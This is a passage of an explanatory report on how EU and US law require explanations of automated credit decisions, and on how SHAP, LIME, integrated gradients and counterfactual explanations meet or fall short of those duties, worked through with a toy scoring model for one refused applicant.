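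If an authority recalculated every score and got the same results, it would confirm how the agency calculated them, but not that the agency was right to use age, sex or address, or that people with low scores fail to pay their phone bills.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would make clear that a company may rely on a fully automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned in its position on the proposal that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

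None of this is law as of December 2026, and Article 22 still has the wording that applied when the Court decided CK's case. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. The final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also agrees a position, as White explained in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

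### Explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists these uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and a bank that builds one for its own use is both provider and deployer.

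Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Most of this information is about performance, and it goes to the bank rather than to Ana.

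Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A loan officer whose screen shows only "40" and "refuse" may be able to override the model, but has no way to tell when to do so. An auditor assessing compliance with this article would want to watch officers at work, preferably on some cases that the model is known to get wrong.

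Only Article 86 gives Ana a right of her own. It entitles her to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the "main elements" of the decision itself (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the Commission's consolidated text). The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in any Annex III area except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

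This right is broader than the one in the GDPR because the decision need not be fully automated. It would cover Ana if a loan officer considered her score and then refused her. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR is the more likely basis for explaining a fully automated refusal. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit also entitles borrowers to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

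Article 86 is vague about what an explanation must contain. Górski, who believes that the law should require justifications, notes that the article was a late addition to the Act and argues for a broad reading of "explanation". The "main elements" of Ana's refusal could be only the facts that counted against her, or they could also include the lending rule that made those facts relevant. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice attributed the same purpose to the GDPR right, so it may well interpret Article 86 this way too. If so, a lender that told Ana only that "a credit model contributed to our assessment" would not meet the requirement.

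### Whether Article 86 applies yet

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so the new date applies to them.

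The amended *Article 113*, as Holistic AI reproduces it, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for every provision without an exception, and it makes no exception for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore been in force since that date. Before the postponement, a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had told consumers to expect the right on the same date.

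Others think that the Article 86 right to an explanation has been postponed too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the right's "practical reach" as following the high-risk timetable. One argument for this view is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A credit applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring.

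A better argument comes from Article 111(2). As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed date "only if" the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include deployers, and every credit model in use today came into service before December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that it owes Ana nothing under Article 86 now, and will owe her nothing later unless it significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

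The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but lenders have a serious argument that they need not comply with it yet. An auditor who reports a breach of Article 86 in December 2026 is taking a side on this question and should say so. People may also find the right hard to use until the end of 2027, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is in Section 3 of Chapter III and so does not apply until then.

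### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, Ana's rights would come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells her she can ask for them within 60 days. These rules apply whether a loan officer or a model refuses her.

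The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 40 and we require 60" would accurately describe how the lender decided, but it would not be a lawful statement of reasons. The lender could instead write "level of debt" and "recent missed payment".

Two such phrases would probably be enough, since the lender need not explain how each factor counted against her. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But the lender must disclose a principal reason for refusal even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

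An applicant may therefore learn less from an American notice than from the kind of statement the Court suggested for CK. Ana would not learn from the two phrases that the lender would have approved her if she had had only one of the two problems. But she need not prove that the decision was automated, or even suspect that a model was involved. The lender still has this duty when it buys its scores from another company. It can't meet the duty by telling her that it obtained a credit report.

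Even in the toy model, it can be unclear which reasons are "principal". Ana's short history took 5 points off her score, so a lender that ranks features by points lost could list it third. But removing it would not have changed the decision, and a lender that uses that test would leave it out. The problem is worse for debt and the missed payment, because 15 of the points she lost come from the combination of the two, and the lender has to decide how to divide them. Feature attribution methods do this for models with many more interactions, but different methods can divide the same points differently. An auditor checking a notice must first find out what the lender means by a principal reason.

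### A withdrawn circular

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in Circular 2022-03 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

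The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This did not change the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation. Neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain, and applicants can sue lenders that break the rules. A 2026 change to Regulation B's treatment of disparate impact also leaves the duty to give reasons in place.

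Lenders and applicants lost an official statement of how the duty applies to machine learning, and an auditor should no longer use the circular as a criterion. Its argument is still sound, because a lender that cannot tell which factors its model relied on cannot know whether the reasons in its notices are true. The warning about post-hoc explanations is more open to dispute now that no agency endorses it. A lender might say that an approximation is accurate enough if it usually identifies the right factors, but an applicant who received the wrong ones could answer that the law entitles her to the reasons for her own refusal.

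### Colorado's new law

Colorado's SB 26-189, a state law on automated decisions, requires a plain-language account within 30 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no organisation has had to provide one. A formula would not count as plain language. It is less clear whether a short list of factors, of the kind that satisfies Regulation B, would count as an account. Anyone auditing a decision made in 2027 should check which state rules were in force when it was made, and whether a court had suspended any of them.

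### The kind of claim each duty calls for

These duties mostly entitle applicants to know what a decision depended on. None of them entitles Ana to a full description of how the model computes her score, and the Court of Justice regards such a description as a poor explanation. This largely supports the premise that legal criteria seldom concern the mechanism.

The GDPR is a partial exception, because it requires the controller to tell people which data it used. A model can use a fact that does not affect its output, as with the formula that subtracted 5 points from women's scores and later added them back. To list all the data, the controller therefore has to examine the model's inputs, although it does not have to follow the whole calculation.

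| Duty | Who must explain | To whom | Required content | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Person subject to an automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied, including the data used | Mechanism in outline, and dependence |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 December 2027 for Annex III) | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret the output; accuracy and limitations | Mainly performance |
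| AI Act, Article 14 (same date) | Provider, through the system's design | Staff who oversee the system | Enough to interpret, question and override the output | Performance and dependence |
| AI Act, Article 86 (date disputed) | Deployer | Person affected | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Dependence, and arguably justification |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Dependence |
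| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Organisation making the decision | Person affected | Plain-language account within 30 days | Probably dependence |

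## Feature attribution

A lender that refuses Ana credit in the United States must tell her its principal reasons, but its model produces only a score of 40. A feature attribution can help identify those reasons. It divides the difference between her score and a baseline score into a positive or negative contribution from each feature, and the lender then lists the features with the largest negative contributions in the notice. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it was among the explanation methods that financial firms in a 2024 UK survey used most.

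### Dividing Ana's lost points

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In a credit model, SHAP divides a difference in score among the features.

Suppose the lender compares Ana with Ben, an approved applicant who has none of her three problems and scores 80. To explain the 40-point difference, the lender can change Ben's application into Ana's one feature at a time. If high debt comes first, then the missed payment and then the short history, the score falls from 80 to 70, 45 and 40, so debt lowers it by 10 points and the missed payment by 25. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points and debt lowers it by 25. Because the effects depend on the order, the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over all six orders. Debt comes before the missed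 payment in three of them, so it lowers the score by an average of (3 × 10 + 3 × 25) / 6 = 17.5 points. The missed payment also accounts for 17.5 points, and the short history for 5.

The general formula for the attribution φ of a feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every group T of features that does not include *j*, including the empty group. |T| is the number of features in the group. The term v(T) is the score of an applicant who has Ana's values for the features in T and Ben's values for the rest, so the second bracket is the change in score when feature *j* also switches to Ana's value. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in T come before *j*. (An exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.) For debt, the four groups give

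−10 × 1/3 − 25 × 1/6 − 10 × 1/6 − 25 × 1/3 = −17.5

for the empty group, the missed payment alone, the short history alone, and both together.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference, here −40. Machine-learning researchers often call this completeness or local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same attribution, as debt and the missed payment do.
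- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Additivity is useful for boosted trees because software can calculate the attributions for each of the 500 trees and add them up. Without a shortcut, a model with 30 features would require scores for more than a billion groups of features. SHAP software therefore often estimates the values from a sample of groups, which introduces random error. Sampling is unnecessary for tree models. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly and quickly.

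Exact calculation removes the sampling error, but the axioms give a unique answer only after someone has chosen a baseline.

### A reason that disappears

Carla, another approved applicant, has a recent missed payment but neither of the other problems. She scores 70, 30 more than Ana. Both missed a payment, so this feature accounts for none of the difference. Because the missed payment is always present, debt now lowers the score by 25 points in every order. The short history still lowers it by 5.

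If the lender's notices list the two largest debits, Ana's notice lists "level of debt" and "recent missed payment" when Ben is the baseline, and "level of debt" and "short credit history" when Carla is. One of the principal reasons changes even though the model and Ana are the same. The new reason is based on a feature that never changes a decision at the lender's threshold.

Stating an attribution as a percentage hides its dependence on the baseline, and a customer who doesn't know the baseline learns little from the percentage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example from an association of insurance supervisors, in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. The missed payment had a 44% impact on Ana's score with Ben as the baseline, and no impact with Carla as the baseline.

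Each attribution correctly accounts for a different comparison. The best defence of Shapley values is that the legal question can determine which comparison to make. A notice has to explain why the lender refused Ana instead of approving her. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two acceptable methods as examples. One compares the applicant with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline near the passing score, partly because notices should show applicants where they fell short.

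This works well for Ana. The lowest approved score, 65, goes to applicants with a short history and either high debt or a missed payment, but not both. Ana loses 25 points for her missed payment when compared with those who have high debt, and 25 for her debt when compared with those who missed a payment. If the lender gives the two results equal weight, her short history contributes nothing and the notice lists the two features on which her refusal depends.

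| Baseline | Baseline score | Debt | Missed payment | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (no problems) | 80 | −17.5 | −17.5 | −5 | −40 |
| Carla (missed payment only) | 70 | −25 | 0 | −5 | −30 |
| Applicants who just passed, in equal numbers | 65 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 0 | −25 |

The lender still has some choice under the law. If four in five of the applicants who just passed had missed a payment, Ana would lose 20 points for debt and only 5 for the missed payment.

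Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison applicants can matter. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five simulations, they calculated exact Shapley values for 400 refused applicants against 50 applicants who had just passed. Choosing those 50 for their similarity to the refused applicant, instead of at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. The model's errors mattered much less, since replacing the model with the true formula used to generate the defaults changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

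In the most extreme case found, an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available credit. Late payment was the main reason when she was compared with a random group. The main reason changed to her credit use when she was compared with similar applicants, who had all paid late too but used only 27% of their credit on average. Both groups fit the description "slightly above the passing score", so the regulation's example doesn't settle which reason to give her. A lender could therefore choose the comparison group that produces the reason it prefers.

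### What a debit of 17.5 points means

The debit for Ana's debt differs from the number of points she would gain by paying it off. With Ben as the baseline, the debit is 17.5 points, but removing the debt would raise her score by 25, to 65. Removing the missed payment would also raise it by 25. Removing both would raise it by 35, not 50, because removing either one eliminates the entire 15-point joint penalty. The Shapley value divides this penalty equally between the two features, so each feature's debit is its own 10 points plus 7.5.

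Splitting a joint penalty between features can leave the most important problem off a notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a default probability *p*, so a higher number is worse for the applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley value is 2 each for the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if the record of credit use was a mistake, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either of the listed problems, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

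Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking features by the effect of removing each one can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, removing one makes no difference, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. The Shapley value handles this case better because it would split the penalty between them. No ranking rule suits every kind of interaction, and the regulation does not specify one.

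The difficulty arises partly because these attributions explain the score, while the applicant wants to know about the refusal. A lender can apply the Shapley formula to the decision instead, by setting v(T) to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With Ben as the baseline, Ana's debt and missed payment then get −0.5 each and her short history gets 0. This removes the short history from the list, but the result still depends on the baseline. With Carla as the baseline, debt gets −1 and everything else gets 0.

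### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's scores for applications similar to one applicant's. To explain Ana's score, the software makes many altered copies of her application and gets the model's score for each. It then finds the weighted sum of the features that best matches these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The coefficients of this sum are the attributions.

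LIME's coefficients depend on which applicants count as close to Ana. If LIME uses only Ana and the three applicants who each differ from her in one feature, the coefficients are −25 for debt, −25 for the missed payment and −5 for the short history. These are exactly the effects of changing each feature alone, but the same formula would give Ben 95 points when he has 80. If LIME weights all eight kinds of applicant equally, the coefficients are −17.5, −17.5 and −5, and the formula gives even Ana the wrong score, 43.75. For a model with many features, the software usually generates the altered copies of an applicant at random, so two runs can also give different results.

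Integrated gradients is a method for models whose score changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It follows a straight line from the baseline's values to the applicant's and measures the gradient at each point, which is how steeply the score changes when one feature changes slightly. For feature *j*, the attribution is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

where *x* stands for the applicant's values, *b* for the baseline's values and *f* for the score. Between Ben and Ana, debt and the missed payment rise together from 0 to 1. When both have reached α, the slope for debt is −10 − 15α. It goes from −10 to −25 and averages −17.5, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods agree for this formula but not for every model. Most points on the line are also impossible applicants, such as someone with half a missed payment. The method is no use for boosted trees, because their scores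 change in jumps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

Mixing the features of two real applicants can produce an applicant who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov mention credit limit, balance and utilisation, which is the balance divided by the limit. Replacing just one of these with another applicant's value creates a record that no applicant could have. The model will still give it a score, but nothing in the training records shows whether that score is sensible. Sudjianto and Burakov replace all three features together as a block, which keeps them consistent. They do not check whether combinations of different blocks are plausible.

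Another approach keeps the correlations in the data. It defines v(T) as the average score of applicants who share Ana's values for the features in T, so every applicant in the calculation is real. But a feature the model ignores can get a debit. Suppose the lender sends a reminder letter to everyone who misses a payment and nobody else, and the letter appears in the data but not in the formula. Applicants who received the letter have lower scores on average, so this approach would assign the letter some of the debit that should go to the missed payment.

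Breaking the correlations is safer for an adverse action notice, because the commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons from a scoring system to "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the letter was not scored. Someone investigating what information a model picks up indirectly might prefer to keep the correlations.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) objects instead that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients can all credit "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. A model may still use such a variable to cancel out noise in another feature. An attribution that credits the suppressor then describes the model correctly, and would mislead only someone who took it as evidence that the suppressor itself is related to default.

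### From attributions to a notice

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for writing notices, and Shanklin and colleagues examine it in detail. The lender first groups its features into factors that an applicant would recognise, so several measures of credit history might become one factor. It then chooses a reference profile that would be approved and calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to that profile. The factors that count most against the applicant become the principal reasons. The Wells Fargo researchers use a strong profile as their example, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature, but the procedure also allows a profile close to the cutoff.

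The lender has to group the features into factors before it calculates Shapley values. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a factor's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its features' values, so a lender cannot get it by adding up the output of ordinary SHAP software. Suppose a 12-point penalty applies only to applicants who have three particular problems. Each problem then accounts for 4 points. If the lender treats two of them as one factor, that factor accounts for 6 points, whereas adding their separate values would give 8.

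An auditor with black-box access can check the finished notice against the model in two ways. The auditor can remove the stated reasons and see whether the refusal goes away, or keep only the stated reasons, set the other features to a baseline and see whether the refusal remains. "Level of debt" and "recent missed payment" pass both checks when Ben is the baseline, since Ana would score 75 without these problems and 45 with only them. The notice based on comparing her with Carla, "level of debt" and "short credit history", passes the removal check, because Ana would score 70 without those problems. But the lender would approve an applicant with only those two problems, who would score 65, so the stated reasons are not enough to explain the refusal.

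Researchers have turned both checks into measures of faithfulness, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that tests how well the attributions predict changes in the score, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They conclude that "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the explanation should tell the reader. It seems reasonable to expect a notice of principal reasons to pass both checks in a case as simple as Ana's. But the auditor should choose the baseline independently, because if Carla supplies the values for the second check, the missed payment stays in place and the faulty notice passes.

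FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested commercial explanation tools for consumer lending in 2023. Shanklin and colleagues note that those tests assessed the disclosed reasons by different criteria. An auditor who hears that a tool did well should therefore find out what the testers counted as a good reason.

Some ratings of explanation methods do not involve tests. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods from 1 to 5 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. SHAP got 5 on two of three aspects of faithfulness, and LIME got 2 on all three. They produced the scores by asking ChatGPT for estimates and revising them in light of the literature. They say that the resulting compliance scores do not prove legal compliance, and a bank could not use them to show that its own explanations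 are accurate.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

A more general result limits what anyone can infer from an attribution alone. Suppose a model has one feature, the amount of debt, and gives 60 points both to an applicant who owes €20,000 and to a baseline applicant who owes €5,000. Efficiency requires the attribution to equal the difference between their scores, which is zero. But around €20,000, the score might be flat or fall by a point for every extra €1,000. The attribution is zero in both cases, so it cannot show whether a little more debt would lower the applicant's score.

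Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem is widespread. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete, as the efficiency axiom requires, and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get on its own.

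The theorem imagines a user who wants to know which of two things a model does when one feature changes a little, such as whether the score rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution. Whatever rule the user follows to reach a conclusion,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity is the probability of correctly recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the other, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can do better than guessing.

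The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that interests the user. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. The proof uses these bends to give the same attribution to two models that behave differently near the applicant. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do reveal their behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues did not prove the theorem for yes-or-no features like Ana's. Boosted trees do not strictly meet the second condition because their scores move in steps, but the example with €20,000 of debt works just as well with steps.

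The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and took 20 test cases. For each case, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and measured how the model's output changed. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also often failed.

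These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to tell an applicant what to change, but weaker evidence against using it to explain a difference from a baseline, which does not require predicting the effect of small changes. SHAP also may not do as badly on boosted trees as it did on neural networks. But an auditor who wants to know the effect of small changes can change the inputs slightly and see how the output responds, without using SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries, which is not many for loan-scoring software, would detect a given level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

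### Methods and models that disagree

People often have several attributions for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

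The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients. One measure was the fraction of top features that two methods share. (The two-reason notices based on Ben and Carla score one half on this measure.) For a neural network trained on a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each.

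Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Feature attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients measures a difference from a baseline. But a lender that has run six methods has up to six lists of reasons. If its policy doesn't specify the method in advance, an auditor cannot tell whether the lender chose its list for accuracy.

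Retraining a model can also change which features are ranked as most important. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with different random seeds and found that the importance ranking was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that this is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. For instance, income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one model may rely more on income and an equally accurate one more on the ratio. A ranking without ties that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them.

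Caraker and colleagues infer that the reasons in a lender's notices could depend on the random seed. Their theorem does not quite establish this, because it is about global rankings, which summarise a feature's importance over many people. There is also some evidence that the strongest features have fairly stable ranks. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the features with the most and the least predictive power kept stable positions, while others moved around a lot. It suggests that a feature with an unstable rank may be a poor choice for an adverse action notice.

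That suggestion is questionable, because a notice has to be true of the model the lender used to refuse the applicant. If she lost most of her points under that model for a short credit history, that is the reason, even if she would have lost them for something else under another model. The same objection applies to Caraker and colleagues' proposal to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report ties. The average is more stable, but it may not describe the model the lender used. Instability is a better reason to worry about the model than about the explanation. Two people with identical records might get different reasons, both accurate, because the lender refitted its model between their applications.

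### What an auditor may infer

A nonzero exact Shapley value is good evidence that a model uses a feature. If the calculation takes missing values directly from a baseline applicant, a nonzero result means the model would give different scores to some two applicants who differ only in that feature. This refutes a lender's claim that its score ignores the feature. If the software only estimates the Shapley value, a small result may be sampling error, and if it preserves correlations between features, the result may reflect the model's use of a correlated feature instead.

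A feature can get an attribution of zero even when the model uses it. Ana's missed payment gets zero when Carla is the baseline, although the formula subtracts up to 25 points for it.

An attribution can also support a ranked statement, such as "compared with applicants who just passed, Ana lost the most points for debt". To verify the statement, the auditor needs the model version, the baseline, the grouping of features, the treatment of correlations and the scale of the score. The scale matters because it changes the averages. Log-odds of 0 and 4 average 2, but the average of the corresponding probabilities has log-odds of 1.05. With these records, the auditor can recalculate a sample of attributions and compare them with the notices that the lender sent. If the lender did not keep these records, nobody can confirm that its stated reasons were the principal ones.

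Even a correct ranking does not show that people with high debt default more often, or that the lender may lawfully count that debt against them. It also does not show whether Ana would get the loan if she paid off her debt. To find that out, someone has to change the debt in her application and run the model again.

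## Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual tests

If the lender reran Ana's application without the high debt, the model would give her 65 points and the lender would approve her. The lender could tell her, "With lower debt, you would have been approved." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. An auditor could use the same run as evidence about the model. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one input, holds the rest fixed and records whether the output changes.

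Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual tests use the same calculation but select changes to the input differently. Someone writing an explanation looks for a change that alters the prediction and reports it. An auditor running a test chooses the change before knowing the result, and has to report the result whether or not the prediction changed.

### The smallest change that works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations. They define these as statements that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in the variables is as small as possible. In one of their examples, an applicant with an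 income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one if her income had been £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the model works.

To find the smallest change, they solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's actual data is x, and x′ is an altered version. The model's output for x′ is f(x′), and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the data have changed. The weight λ sets the penalty for missing y′. It has no upper limit, and once it is large enough, any altered version that misses y′ scores worse than one that reaches it. In practice, the software raises λ in steps until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

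For Ana, let *f* be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so that y′ is 1, and let each changed feature add 1 to the distance. If λ is only 0.5, the cheapest option is to change nothing, which costs 0.5 and leaves her refused. At λ = 10, the costs are:

| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision | Distance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | refuse | 0 | 10 |
| Longer credit history | 45 | refuse | 1 | 11 |
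| No high debt | 65 | approve | 1 | 1 |
| No missed payment | 65 | approve | 1 | 1 |
| Neither high debt nor missed payment | 75 | approve | 2 | 2 |

Lower debt and no missed payment tie as the smallest change that would have gotten Ana approved. Either explanation would be true, and the formula gives the lender no reason to prefer one, so the lender chooses which one to give her.

Removing the debt is sufficient to change the decision, but not necessary, because removing the missed payment would also do it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones for individual cases. A sufficient reason does not show that the change it describes is the only way to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals,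 and a single sentence could give Ana both.

A US lender that told the applicant only about the debt would take a risk, since the missed payment is probably a principal reason too. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) distinguish the purposes of the two kinds of explanation. Principal reasons identify what counted against an applicant, while a counterfactual describes what would get her a different answer. The EU Court of Justice's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was closer to a counterfactual.

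### Measuring the size of a change

Counting changed features is too crude for features such as income, where a change can be large or small. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which divides the change in each feature *k* by its median absolute deviation and adds up the results. To find this deviation, one takes the feature's median in the data, works out how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change therefore counts as small if people in the data differ widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

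Suppose a refused applicant could get approved either by paying off €6,000 of debt or by staying in her job for another 24 months. If the median absolute deviations are €4,000 and 12 months, dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 1.5 and 2, so the lender tells her to pay off the debt. A second lender would apply the same approval rule to the same applicant, but its customers' debts vary less, with a deviation of €2,000. Paying off the debt now has a distance of 3, so this lender tells her to stay in her job.

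The formula also fails for yes-or-no features like Ana's. If one answer is more common than the other, the median absolute deviation is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. A developer has to choose another scale, and the choice affects which explanations people receive.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure can matter, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what inputs would produce an average prediction for a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With a distance based on squared, unscaled differences, the answer was an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. With their recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

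Barocas and colleagues object to any scale based only on the data, because what matters to an applicant is how much money, effort or time the change would take. This varies from person to person, and the lender usually does not know it.

### Whether the applicant can use it

Ana can pay off her debt, but she can only wait for the missed payment to stop counting as recent. If she wants a loan soon, the debt is more useful to mention. But if the missed payment is an error in her file, she needs to hear about it so that she can have it corrected and contest the refusal. Wachter and colleagues list understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one in future as separate aims of an explanation. Only Ana knows whether she really missed the payment, so the lender can't tell which of the two counterfactuals is more useful to her without asking.

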